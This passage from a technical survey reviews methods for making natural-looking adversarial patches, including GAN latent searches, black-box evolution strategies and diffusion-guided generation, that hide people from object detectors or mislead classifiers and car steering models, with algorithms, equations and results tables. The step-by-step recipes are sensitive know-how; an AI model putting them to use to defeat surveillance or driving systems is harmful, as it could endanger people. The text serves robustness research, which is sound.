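A penalty can also make the patch duller without aiming for resemblance. Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, objects that AdvCam needs a new pattern for each scene, which loses the main advantage of a patch. Shao's penalty pulls the patch towards a blank white image, because white areas of a printed page have no ink. The resulting patch works in any scene and looks like a faded version of a conventional patch, so it is less conspicuous but no more natural.

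Shao placed 70×70-pixel patches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 224×224 pixels and measured how often a classifier gave the label the attacker wanted. The brightness range is the share of the full brightness scale that a patch uses. The other columns show the same patches after Shao altered them.

| Brightness range | As optimised | Uniform colour shift | Random colour drift of 20% | Slight blur |
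|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (conventional) | 89.4% | 90.8% | 83.3% | 47.8% |
| 0.35 | 89.5% | 87.9% | 67.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.24 | 74.2% | 75.3% | 27.3% | 10.1% |

In a digital test, a patch still works without about two thirds of the brightness range. Shifting all its colours together hardly weakens it either, but blurring it over three by three pixels weakens it greatly, so Shao concludes that the attack depends on fine local texture. An attacker can therefore tint the finished patch towards the average colour of its surroundings without retraining it. *CAPGen* (2024) instead matches the surroundings during optimisation, by taking a few base colours from the environment and assigning one to each pixel. It also reports that pattern matters more to the attack than colour.

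The table supports Shao's claim of robustness to noise for the conventional patch, but the restricted patches are much more fragile. With random drift of 20 per cent, the conventional patch loses 6 points and the dullest one loses 47. Bright colours seem to provide a margin of safety, which a restricted patch has already lost before it is printed. Shao photographed printed patches indoors and outdoors and reports that the classifier's confidence stayed similar, but gives no success rate.

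The invisible patch of Dutta and Zhang gives up working in any scene so that it can disappear into one. The program first chooses where in the photograph to put it. For every possible window it adds up, over the pixels,

J(pixel) / S(pixel)

J is a map of how much each part of the image contributed to the correct label, and S estimates how easily a person would notice a change there. S is roughly one divided by the variation between neighbouring pixels, using the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation. On a plain wall, both variations are near zero, so S is large. At a sharp vertical edge, the colours vary from left to right but not from top to bottom, so the smaller variation is near zero and S is still large. On gravel, both variations are high, so S is small. The best window contributes strongly to the correct label and has a busy texture.

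The program then updates the pixels in that window with an unusual rule. It averages the direction of change over red, green and blue, divides by S and multiplies the result by the pixel's present value. All three colour values therefore change by the same factor. A pixel of (200, 100, 50) may become (180, 90, 45), which is darker but has the same hue. Changes in brightness are harder to see than changes in hue, and they are largest where the texture hides them. The objective also penalises visible change, weighted by S.

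Dutta and Zhang tested patches of 84 by 84 pixels, 14 per cent of the image, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The patches made four classifiers label the images "toaster" in 99.1 to 99.6 per cent of cases. They measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares two images using the features of a trained network and gives lower scores to more similar images. On the classifier ResNet-50, the altered area scored 0.12 against the original, compared with 0.74 for a conventional patch. Being harder to see also helped the patch get past several patch defences. When the patch covered only 2 per cent of the image, success on one classifier fell to 72.2 per cent and the altered area became much easier to see, with a score of 0.41, because the same adversarial effect had to fit into fewer pixels. A printed version, adapted to start from a sticker, fooled a classifier in 70 per cent of photographs of five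 kinds of object.

Ablation tests showed that the penalty had almost no effect. As its weight rose from 0 to 13, the structural similarity of the altered area stayed between 0.943 and 0.946. Replacing the update rule with Adam, a standard optimiser that can change each colour value separately, lowered the similarity from 0.97 to 0.13, and the attack's success rate was 100 per cent. So the patch is invisible because the method cannot make most visible changes, not because the objective discourages them.

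### Why the weight is hard to set

A penalty on appearance has a simple weakness, which a single pixel is enough to show. Suppose that moving the pixel by d lowers the detector's score by g · d, and that the penalty for moving it is β · d². The program minimises −g · d + β · d², which gives

d = g / (2β)

Halving the weight β doubles the change. If β is very large, the patch stays a faithful copy of the reference, which does almost nothing, as the ordinary pictures on clothing in the UPC tests showed. If β is very small, the penalty has almost no effect, and the picture disappears under the pattern of a conventional patch. The useful values lie in between and vary, because the sensitivity g depends on the detector, the reference picture and the size of the patch. A weight that suits one artwork may therefore ruin another. AdvCam addresses this by searching for λ separately for each image,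 but that takes repeated runs, and a person still has to judge whether the result looks right.

With a fixed limit ε instead, the pixel in the same example moves by the full ε however small g is. The attacker knows in advance how far the patch can differ from the picture, but not how strong the attack will be. If the limit is too tight for a printed patch to work, the attacker has to loosen it or enlarge the patch.

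Adding attack goals probably makes it harder to balance a patch's attack strength against its natural look. *MVPatch* (2023) combines a measure of visual similarity with an attack on several detectors at once, and each added detector can push the pixels further from the reference. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) attacks a detector's scores, boxes and clean-up step together, with a penalty meant to blend the patch into clothing. According to the paper, the patches could look more natural, and future work could disguise them as common patterns.

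Closeness to one reference picture is a poor measure of whether a patch looks natural, so better tuning would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the reference is a photograph of a dog. The same dog with its head turned looks just as natural, but nearly every pixel differs, so the pixel penalty is large. Coloured speckle over the original photograph looks wrong but gives a much smaller penalty, so a program that has to move away from the reference in order to attack will produce speckle.

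## Searching a GAN for a natural-looking patch

A GAN frees the attacker from copying one particular picture. The attacker takes a trained generator G, which turns a latent vector z into an image G(z), and searches for a vector whose image lowers the detector's score. The standard objective stays the same, with G(z) in place of the patch:

minimise over z: E[ maxᵢ sᵢ(R(I, G(z), θ)) ] + γ · TV(G(z))

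If G generates images of dogs, a dog with its head turned is as acceptable as the original dog, because the formula has no term for distance from a reference photograph.

The program adjusts only z, so it can change the patch only in ways that the generator allows. BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet's thousand object classes, can make a 128 by 128 pixel image from a vector of 120 numbers, called coordinates. The image has 49,152 colour values, but small changes to the vector can move it in at most 120 independent directions. The program still works out how each pixel should change to lower the score, then combines these changes into one change for each coordinate, giving more weight to the pixels that the coordinate affects most.

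For example, suppose a generator with a single coordinate always paints two pixels the same shade, and the detector's score falls by 3 for each unit of brightness in the first pixel and rises by 1 for each unit in the second. A pixel-by-pixel attack would brighten the first pixel and darken the second, and a change of one unit in each would lower the score by 4. The generator has to change both pixels together, so its best one-unit change is to brighten both, which keeps the shade even but lowers the score by only 2.

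Attacks through a GAN's latent space predate naturalistic patches. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained a GAN on unlabelled images, along with a second network, the inverter, that estimates the latent vector behind a given image. To attack a classifier, they start with the inverter's vector for an image, make thousands of random variations of it, and run the classifier on the pictures the GAN generates from them. If no label changes, they widen the range of variation and try again. Among the pictures that fool the classifier, they keep the one whose vector is nearest to the original. In one example, LeNet, an early digit-reading network, classified a handwritten 5 with a fainter vertical stroke as a 3.

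These changes affect the whole image and sometimes alter what it shows. To make a classifier label a church as a tower, the search sharpened the roof and narrowed the building, so that label may be correct. Patches mostly avoid this problem, because a photo of a person with a dog printed on their shirt still shows a person.

### Training the generator or freezing it

The attacker can train the generator and the attack together, or use a finished generator unchanged. PS-GAN, published by Liu and colleagues in 2019, trains them together. As Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe it, the generator takes existing patches and makes them adversarial, while the discriminator pushes them to look real. A further component selects the position where the patch does the most harm. Liu and colleagues tested PS-GAN on traffic-sign recognition and general image classification.

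Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *PhysGAN*, used joint training against models that steer a car from camera video. Their generator makes an advertising sign for the roadside. The program runs a 20-frame clip of a drive past the sign through the steering model's own early layers and feeds the result to the generator. It pastes the generated sign into every frame in the right perspective, and a discriminator compares the generated sign with the original. The program minimises

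L = L_GAN + λ · β · exp(−d / β)

where L_GAN is the usual GAN loss and d measures how far the new sign moves the steering angle. The second term is largest when the sign has no effect and shrinks towards zero as d grows. Its slope is −λ · exp(−d / β), so each further degree of error earns less than the one before, and the program can then give more weight to the sign's appearance.

In recorded driving scenes, the largest steering error on NVIDIA's Dave-2 model was between 11.6 and 17.7 degrees, compared with at most 3.15 for the original signs. Kong and colleagues also printed two signs and drove past them. A McDonald's sign had little effect in the first nine of 20 frames, but the error reached 19.17 degrees in the last, when the sign filled more of the picture. Finally, a human driver at 5 miles per hour turned the wheel by the computed error and reached the kerb in 10 seconds. The conditions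 favoured the attack because the steering model and the generator had both trained on videos from the same place. PhysGAN also gives up much of the freedom that a GAN offers, because its discriminator compares each sign with the original and so works much like a similarity penalty on pixels.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried both approaches against YOLOv3. They wanted one patch at a fixed position to suppress detection of every object in a street scene, including objects that the patch didn't touch. For joint training they used DCGAN, a small GAN, with 1,385 photographs of flowers.

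The first version updated the generator once per round and produced badly distorted patches that had no effect on neighbouring objects. The second version added another generator update after the detector had processed the patched image. These patches looked like flowers, but the flower changed from a dandelion after 2,000 rounds to a daisy after 4,000. The attack didn't improve steadily either. In one run, the detector's confidence in a nearby car rose from 0.52 to 0.68 between rounds 2,500 and 5,000. A third version, with a single generator update at the end of each round, suppressed more objects but no longer produced flowers. Part of the problem is probably that the generator changes during the search, so the same latent vector gives a different picture after every update.

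Freezing the generator kept the flowers more recognisable, especially with BigGAN, with its class set to daisy. But the patches darkened during the search, and one BigGAN patch turned completely black. Randomly changing the brightness and contrast during the search fixed this, and the black background then looked like a field. Another remedy, mixing random values into the patch in each round, kept BigGAN's daisies visible on a black background but turned DCGAN's flowers into noise.

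The table shows how universal patches of each kind performed on 45 test photographs. "Random changes" are the changes of brightness and contrast.

| Patch | mAP | AP for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 80.3 |
| Black square | 4.2 | 55.2 |
| Conventional | 3.4 | 28.4 |
| Frozen BigGAN, random changes (two patches) | 4.4 and 4.1 | 39.3 and 32.0 |
| Frozen BigGAN, random values mixed in | 3.8 | 41.8 |
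| Frozen DCGAN, random changes | 3.8 | 41.2 |
| DCGAN trained jointly | 3.9 | 46.0 |

The search probably darkens its flowers because a black square alone lowers mAP almost as far as the conventional patch does. For the same reason, mAP is almost no help in judging which method is better. The score for people is more informative, and by that score the jointly trained patch is the weakest of the GAN patches. Only the two DCGAN rows compare joint training with freezing fairly, because BigGAN is a much larger network than DCGAN. Those rows differ by less than five points, which is not much on 45 photographs. Preserving the picture is a better reason to freeze the generator.

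### From a random vector to a dog

Hu and colleagues also froze the generator. Later work on GAN patches usually starts from their method or compares against it.

1. The program draws 120 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These are the coordinates of the starting vector z.
2. BigGAN turns z into a picture. It has a separate input for the class of object, which stays fixed at "dog".
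3. As in the standard loop, the program pastes the picture onto the clothing of every person in a batch of photographs, here eight at a time, and runs the detector on the result.
4. The loss for a photograph is the largest product of objectness and person probability among its boxes. The program averages it over the batch and adds the smoothness penalty with a weight of 0.1.
5. The program traces the effect of each pixel on this loss back through the detector, then through the generator, to the 120 coordinates, and moves each coordinate a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. (The published formula adds the gradient, which would raise the loss, so the sign must be a slip.)
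6. If a coordinate has gone above a bound τ, the program sets it back to τ, and if it has fallen below −τ, back to −τ. Then the next batch begins.

The search passes through INRIA's 614 training photographs a thousand times. It keeps the vector within a bound because a generator learns to make good pictures only from the kind of vectors it was trained on. If the search moves too far from them, the generator may produce distorted images, and the patch will no longer look natural.

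The default bound is 50, which is very loose. A coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds 3 in absolute value about once in 370 draws. In a vector of 120 coordinates, the chance that any exceeds 4 in absolute value is below 1 per cent. Coordinates as large as 5 therefore almost never occur in BigGAN's training. A typical training vector has a length of about 11, the square root of 120, while a vector with every coordinate at the bound would have a length of about 548. Even a bound of 3 would allow vectors three times as long as usual.

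A bound of 50 can still stop a coordinate that keeps moving in one direction. The search makes about 77,000 updates, and each one moves a coordinate by roughly 0.01 at most, so a coordinate that always moved the same way would reach 50 in about 5,000 updates. Coordinates that go back and forth would never get near it, so the bound does little to keep the vector close to those BigGAN was trained on. The default patches more likely keep looking like dogs because the class is fixed, the search penalizes roughness, and it starts from an ordinary vector.

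Hu and colleagues also plot five patches against the largest coordinate of each finished vector, and find that this coordinate correlates with both naturalness and attack strength. This supports the idea that the vector's size matters, but does not show that 50 is a sensible place to stop.

### How well the dog patch works

On YOLOv4-tiny, the best-known dog patch lowered mAP from 100 to 8.67, while a plain grey rectangle lowered it to 64.74 and a white one to 59.66. Covering part of the person therefore accounts for only about 40 points of the 91-point drop. The next table gives mAP on INRIA for patches optimised on one detector and tested on all six.

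| Optimised on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 56.67 | 34.93 | 41.46 | 56.29 | 37.46 | 61.78 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 31.61 | 28.81 | 10.02 | 65.13 | 18.61 | 55.08 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 34.68 | 37.79 | 21.69 | 46.80 | 8.67 | 59.97 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.26 | 39.05 | 37.06 | 51.46 | 29.06 | 42.47 |
| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny together | 49.42 | 35.46 | 25.29 | 51.71 | 18.51 | 61.28 |
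| Plain grey | 72.66 | 74.17 | 67.52 | 66.52 | 64.74 | 61.54 |

Most patches transfer to some extent within the YOLO family, but on Faster R-CNN the patch optimised on YOLOv4-tiny is hardly more effective than a grey one. Oddly, the patch optimised on YOLOv3-tiny works better against YOLOv3 than the patch optimised on YOLOv3 itself, although both came from the same generator. The search on YOLOv3 could in principle have found the first patch, or a better one, but did not. Optimising on three detectors together also gave a weaker patch against YOLOv2 than optimising on YOLOv4-tiny alone. The search seems to settle on whatever it finds near its starting point.

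The score depends on the starting vector. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* gives results for three starting vectors on YOLOv4-tiny, with a mean of 14.95 and a standard deviation of 4.44. The 8.67 patch is one of the three, so the other two averaged about 18. A single published score for a GAN patch may therefore be the best of several runs. The score also varies with the subject and the generator. A peacock patch scored 25.16 on YOLOv4-tiny, and three anime faces from StyleGAN2, another GAN, scored between 34.34 and 40.24.

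The size of the patch has a larger effect. Hu and colleagues express it as a fraction of the box around the person, and in a separate test on YOLOv4-tiny they obtained these AP scores:

| Scale | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 1.64 | 5.92 | 17.27 | 36.82 | 74.60 | 95.04 |

The normal scale is 0.2, or about 30 by 40 centimetres on an adult. The AP at that scale is 17.27, close to the two weaker runs, so this test may have used a different patch from the one that scored 8.67. Halving the scale to 0.1 raises the AP to 74.60, and a grey rectangle of the normal size lowers the AP further than this smaller patch does. A patch the size of a small chest motif would therefore lose nearly all of its effect. At the normal scale, people who fill more than a fifth of the photograph are harder to hide, with an AP of 27.59 against 16.91 for the rest.

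Hu and colleagues printed the patch on a T-shirt at the normal scale. The wearer and a second person in an ordinary shirt stood about two metres from the camera and moved a step in each direction. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the wearer without the shirt. With it, recall was 23.80 per cent in a laboratory, 24.49 in a living room, 38.46 in a hallway, 43.14 on grass and 44.33 on a balcony. In a further outdoor test, reported in the *Supplemental Materials*, recall was 50.5 per cent when the wearer faced the camera and 82.4 per cent when they turned their body. Neither test included a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog, so they don't separate the effect of the optimised patch from that of any large print.

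The weakest results came from simulating wear and movement with rotation, shifts, creases, occlusion and blur. The team applied these changes to the patch first only in testing, then also during the search.

| Change applied in the test | Search without the change | Search with the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| Rotation in the plane of the image | 13.42 | 10.16 |
| Creases | 12.77 | 15.03 |
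| Turning away from the camera | 26.25 | 27.77 |
| Random shifts | 30.15 | 31.63 |
| Random occlusion | 34.92 | 37.25 |
| All changes, including blur | 63.37 | 60.44 |

Including the changes in the search is the usual way to make a conventional patch robust. Here it made the patch slightly weaker for most of the changes, and with all of them together mAP was still 60.44, about the same as with an unmoved, uncreased grey rectangle. Averaged over three starting vectors, the results look a little better for the method, particularly against occlusion, where including occlusion in the search lowered mAP from 38.57 to 30.51. Most of the other differences are smaller than the spread between runs.

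Hu and colleagues suspect that the latent space is too small to contain a patch that works under all the changes at once. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, make the same criticism of GAN patches in general. The explanation is plausible, since 120 coordinates leave little room to meet many demands, but the experiment can't establish it. Any patch would work less well if it were half covered or had slipped off the chest, and the test includes no conventional patch under the same changes. The search may also have stopped early, as it did on YOLOv3. The shirt worked better than the simulated result of 60.44 would suggest, perhaps because a person who takes one step and mostly faces the camera bends and hides the patch less than the simulation does.

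### A flower for every photograph

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues searched for generated flower images that make an image classifier give a label the attacker chooses. A classifier gives each picture only one label, so a flower in the corner can be enough to change it. The researchers trained their own generator with a standard software package on only 945 flower photographs, which an automatic tool had collected from Google Images.

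The program draws a random vector of 128 coordinates, generates a flower, cuts away the background and pastes the flower into the lower right corner of a batch of photographs. It then minimises

L = ℓ(target label) − λ · ℓ(true label)

where ℓ is the classifier's usual loss for a given label, which is low when the classifier is confident in that label. At each step, every coordinate moves by exactly 0.01 in the direction that lowers L. When the flower fools a large enough share of a batch, the program checks it on a separate set of photographs. If the flower fails, the program starts again from a new random vector.

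Each attempt takes 20 steps, so no coordinate of the vector can move more than 0.2 from its starting value. The vector therefore stays typical of those the generator saw in training, and the method needs no bound. It relies on trying many flowers, while Hu and colleagues start from one vector and move it for tens of thousands of steps.

Doan and colleagues found their flower patches using 100 ImageNet photographs, then tested them on the full validation set of 50,000. Four flowers, tested on three classifiers, produced the target label in 94.1 to 95.1 per cent of cases. When one of them was moved to nine positions in the image, its success rate stayed between 91.8 and 96.5 per cent. The flowers covered 10 to 20 per cent of the image.

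As a control, Doan and colleagues pasted 256 randomly chosen flowers into photographs and counted any wrong label as a success. The error rate on 1,000 ImageNet photographs was 30.5 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent without a patch, so an ordinary flower of this size has little effect. The target labels in the main test were custard apple, artichoke, pineapple and conch. Doan and colleagues say they chose these at random, but three are plants with overlapping scales or segments, which a flower could easily come to resemble. A target such as "fire engine" would be a harder test of whether the method can reach any label.

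The method also worked on face recognition. On PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures, one flower made a network label 97.28 per cent of the pictures as Barack Obama. Flowers made for one network varied in how well they fooled others, even when any wrong label counted. One flower fooled SqueezeNet, a small network, on 99 per cent of images but fooled the larger WideResNet50 on only 36 per cent. Flowers made for WideResNet50 fooled other networks more than 60 per cent of the time.

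### Searching without the detector's gradient

Zhao and colleagues needed only a classifier's labels, but the patch searches by Hu and colleagues and by Doan and colleagues are white-box attacks, which trace the loss back through the model. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, used BigGAN against detectors whose inside they treated as hidden. Their program uses an evolution strategy, which estimates the gradient from the detector's outputs alone. It makes n copies of the current vector z, adds random noise εᵢ, scaled by a small number σ, to each copy, generates the n patches and measures the loss Lᵢ that each one gives. The estimate is

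g = (1 / nσ) · Σᵢ Lᵢ · εᵢ

For example, suppose there is one coordinate, σ = 0.1, and two copies with noise +1 and −1. If their losses are 0.60 and 0.64, then g = (0.60 − 0.64) / 0.2 = −0.2. The loss falls by 0.2 for each unit the coordinate rises, so the program should raise it. With 120 coordinates, changes to the others also affect the loss, so the estimate for each one is rougher, but it improves as n grows.

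A small latent space helps most when the attacker has to estimate a useful direction by trial, because 120 coordinates take far fewer trials than tens of thousands of pixels. Lapid and colleagues used 50 to 110 copies per round for 1,000 rounds, with a bound of 10 on each coordinate. They found that BigGAN's patches often became abstract, even though BigGAN receives a fixed class, so they added a penalty from a separate image classifier that pulls the patch towards the chosen class. This finding casts some doubt on the claim by Hu and colleagues that fixing BigGAN's class guarantees a picture of that class.

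The table gives each method's best result, measured as AP for people on INRIA. L-DETR is built on a transformer, unlike the other detectors.

| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Evolution strategy on pixels | 77.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 87.7 |
| Random search in the latent space | 68.2 | 67.1 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 87.0 |
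| Sparse-RS, a random search over small squares | 41.6 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| Evolution strategy in the latent space | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 57.3 |
| White-box GAN patch | 16.9 | 14.5 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| White-box conventional patch | 8.4 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 43.7 | 85.9 |

The evolution strategy did poorly on pixels, and random search did poorly in the latent space. Only the evolution strategy in the latent space worked well, so the generator helps the search as well as the patch's appearance. This combination even beat both white-box attacks on L-DETR, but that is probably due more to Lapid and colleagues running those attacks with the attacks' original settings than to any advantage in searching without the gradient. The figures for their own method are the best of eight runs on each detector, and on Tiny-YOLOv4 those runs ranged from 16.3 to 33.3. They report no grey-patch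 control, though the weak pixel attacks roughly indicate the effect of a harmless patch.

The attack needs many queries and the detector's confidence scores, which some systems don't return. Lapid and colleagues put the number of queries at 110,000, or 110 copies in each of 1,000 rounds. But their formula averages each copy's loss over a set of photographs, so the true number is higher if each photograph counts as a query.

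MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, criticise the number of queries this search needs. Their attack changes pixels directly, without trying to make the patch look like a picture, and suppressed the main object in 77.5 per cent of images on YOLOv5. They report that it uses 49 queries per image in one place and 1,079 in another. Even the higher figure is about a hundredth of 110,000, but each patch fits only one image, so the attacker needs new queries for the next. The GAN's universal patch needs its queries only once, so it uses fewer in total after about a hundred images if the other attack needs 1,079 for each.

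There is little evidence that the black-box patch works when printed. In *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning*, a survey of their own group's research, Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues (2023) say that printed patches concealed people in real-world tests, but give no figures. The paper by Lapid and colleagues reports only digital tests and leaves real-world tests to future work.

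## Steering a diffusion model with a detector's gradient

A GAN turns its latent vector into a picture in one pass, so an attacker who leaves the generator unchanged can usually adjust only its input. A diffusion model makes a picture over many steps, and the attacker can intervene at the start, partway through or at the end. Lin, Chu and colleagues describe *Diffusion to Confusion* as the first use of diffusion models for naturalistic patches against object detectors. They repeatedly take a picture halfway back to noise and let the model denoise it again. Later methods adjust the starting noise or the nearly finished picture. The point of intervention affects how much denoising the adversarial change must survive and how much computing the search needs.

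### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model trains on pictures mixed with noise. The noise level t runs from 0, a clean picture, to T, which is usually 1,000 and leaves almost nothing but noise. The noisy picture at level t is

x(t) = √a(t) · x(0) + √(1 − a(t)) · z

where x(0) is the clean picture and z is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The schedule a(t) is fixed in advance and falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. The formula goes straight to any noise level, so nobody has to add the noise bit by bit. For Stable Diffusion, a widely used public model, the standard schedule gives these weights:

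| Noise level t | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 700 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The model is a network that receives the noisy picture, the level t and usually a text prompt, and predicts the noise. Call its prediction n. Solving the first equation for the clean picture, with n in place of z, gives an estimate:

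x̂ = (x(t) − √(1 − a(t)) · n) / √a(t)

At high noise levels this estimate is vague, because the network has little to go on. The program therefore doesn't stop there. It mixes the estimate with the predicted noise again, at a level lower by s:

x(t − s) = √a(t − s) · x̂ + √(1 − a(t − s)) · n

Then the network makes a new prediction from the cleaner picture. This rule, called DDIM, adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture. It still works when s is large, so the program can finish in a few dozen steps or fewer.

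For example, suppose a pixel has a clean value of 0.5 and the noise is 1, with weights of 0.8 on the clean value and 0.6 on the noise. The noisy value is then 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate of the clean value is (1.0 − 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.575, which is slightly too bright. At the next level, with weights of 0.96 and 0.28, the pixel becomes 0.552 + 0.252 = 0.804, and the network predicts the noise again from that value.

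Working on full-size pictures is slow, so Stable Diffusion and other latent diffusion models work on a compressed version called the latent. An encoder turns the picture into the latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into a full-size picture. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432 colour values. The equations stay the same, with the latent in place of the picture. An attacker who adjusts the latent has far more freedom than with BigGAN's 120 coordinates, but also more ways to spoil the picture.

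The prompt usually acts through a trick called classifier-free guidance. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

n = n(empty) + w · (n(prompt) − n(empty))

The guidance scale w is often 7.5. A larger value pushes the picture harder towards the prompt.

### Restarting from a half-noised picture

The method in *Diffusion to Confusion* replaces the generator in the GAN search with this noising and denoising.

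1. Stable Diffusion makes a first patch from pure noise and a prompt such as "A high quality photo of a car". A second, negative prompt lists things to avoid, such as deformed shapes.
2. The program adds fresh random noise to the stored patch, up to level 500 of 1,000.
3. The model denoises the result with the same prompt. The outcome, P′, resembles the stored patch P but is not identical to it.
4. As in the standard loop, the program pastes randomly altered copies of P′ onto the people in a batch of photographs and runs the detector.
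5. The program computes the same loss as in the GAN search by Hu and colleagues.
6. The program traces the loss back through the detector, the decoder and each denoising step, changes the stored patch slightly, and returns to step 2.

The detector receives only cleaned-up versions of the stored patch. If an update adds coloured speckle to a picture of a car, the noise in step 2 hides much of it, and the network tends not to restore it because photographs of cars rarely contain speckle. A change in the shape of a headlight or the colour of the paint is more likely to survive. The loss doesn't penalise moving away from the first picture, so the car may change a good deal as long as it remains a plausible car under the model.

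Lin and colleagues start from a generated picture because the model may reproduce a real photograph badly, while a picture generated from the prompt already matches it. This limits the subjects to what the model can draw.

Step 6 is the most demanding. To trace a gradient through the network, the program has to keep the intermediate results of every pass in memory, so memory use rises with the number of passes. Moving one level at a time from pure noise would take 1,000 passes. *Diffusion to Confusion* moves 166 levels at a time, so a start from pure noise takes six passes (at levels 1,000, 834, 668, 502, 336 and 170) and a restart at level 500 takes three (at 500, 334 and 168). Even with three passes, the team's single graphics card could process only eight photographs at a time for most detectors, four for YOLOv3 and one for YOLOv4.

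*BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) avoids most of this computation by leaving the network out of the gradient. It uses 25 passes and treats n as a constant, so each DDIM step multiplies the gradient by √(a(t − s) / a(t)). Over all the steps, these factors multiply to 1 / √a(t), where t is the starting noise level. The gradient for the noisy latent is therefore the gradient for the finished latent times a fixed number. The network still runs forwards, so the model still produces the patch, but the gradient ignores how the network's output changes with the latent. The approximation seems good enough in practice, since the patch hid people from YOLOv4-tiny in 79.1 per cent of cases, against 78.9 for the GAN patch.

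### Choosing the noise level

The restart level matters more than any other setting that Lin and colleagues varied. They recommend levels between 0.4 and 0.6 of the full range.

Below about 0.3, they found too little randomness and patches much like those of the GAN method. This is probably because, as the weights above show, most of the picture remains at level 300, so the network has little to fill in and the search comes closer to adjusting the patch directly. At level 0, the search adjusts the patch directly and the diffusion model no longer constrains the result.

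Above about 0.7, the training took longer and the gradient faded. At level 1,000 the stored patch contributes only 7 per cent of its strength, and the network builds a new picture almost from nothing. Changing the stored patch then hardly changes the result, so the gradient gives almost no information about how to improve it. The pictures still look good at high levels, but they drift away from the original subject and the attack has little influence on them. Lin and colleagues tracked the drift by comparing each finished patch with its first version using CLIP, a network that converts pictures into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their content. The step size had little effect on the patch, which is convenient because large steps save the most memory.

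Wang and colleagues also found it best to start from the middle of the noise range, though their procedure is different. They run the DDIM rule backwards from a chosen picture, without adding random noise, to find the noisy latent that leads to it, and then adjust that latent. When they started from level 1,000 with the usual 50 steps, small early changes grew and the picture lost its subject. Starting from the halfway level, with 25 steps, gave a high success rate and pictures closer to the description.

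### What the prompt does

Lin and colleagues tested the prompt's effect on YOLOv4-tiny by using it to generate the first picture but leaving it out of the search. The resulting patch lowered the detector's mAP to 8.21, compared with 8.45 for a dog patch and 7.75 for a car patch when the prompt stayed in. Without the prompt, the patch lost its natural look and gained almost no strength. The prompt therefore weakened the attack unusually little for a constraint, though the evidence comes from one detector and a few pictures, and the team judged the loss of naturalness by eye.

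Text also matters in the harder setting of making patches for car roofs seen from drones. Kong, Liang and Ren (2024), in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, report that without text the search gradually turns into direct optimisation of the patch. In their tests, a GAN and a noise-and-restore method without text both did poorly.

The prompt also influences the patch's strength. Lin and colleagues obtained 16.89 with a cat on YOLOv2 and 24.47 with a princess on YOLOv4, but because the detectors differ, these results don't separate the effect of the subject from that of the detector. They also tried guidance scales from 1 to 20, but they show the pictures without scoring them.

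### The shirt test

Lin and colleagues printed the patch on T-shirts at 40 by 30 centimetres, the size Hu and colleagues had used. They filmed two people with a webcam from about two metres away as they moved back and forth and from side to side, then ran YOLOv4-tiny on the video. Counting only the person in the patterned shirt, mAP was 23.33 and 28.80 in the two indoor scenes and 22.72 and 24.50 in the two outdoor ones. The paper's text quotes only the lower figure of each pair. In two further scenes that allow a direct comparison, mAP was 21.21 and 27.45 for the diffusion shirt and 25.00 and 33.21 for the GAN shirt.

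The diffusion shirt was therefore better by about four and six points, a small margin for so few people and places. Like the GAN shirt, it was filmed without a control. In the digital test on YOLOv4-tiny, an unoptimised generated picture lowered mAP to 63.84, so a shirt printed with such a picture would probably have produced some of the effect. Still, the patch lost only part of its effect when printed, and the test covered both indoor and outdoor light.

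### Changing the starting noise

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, intervene at the very start. They trained their own diffusion model on about 5,000 photographs of cats, compressed by an autoencoder, and then froze both. The search adjusts two quantities that produce the starting noise, its mean μ and its spread σ:

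z = μ + σ · ε

where ε is fresh standard normal noise. If μ is 0 and σ is 1, z is the kind of noise the model trained on. A penalty of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), with a weight of 0.5, grows as the two move away from those values. (The paper prints μ instead of μ², which would reward ever more negative means, so this must be a slip.) The penalty keeps the input close to what the model learned from, which the loose bound in the GAN search hardly does. Two smaller penalties cover smoothness and printable colours.

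The diffusion model's patches were not clearly better than the GAN's, as measured by mAP on INRIA with each patch tested on the detector it was made for.

| Detector | GAN patch | Latent diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 11.73 |
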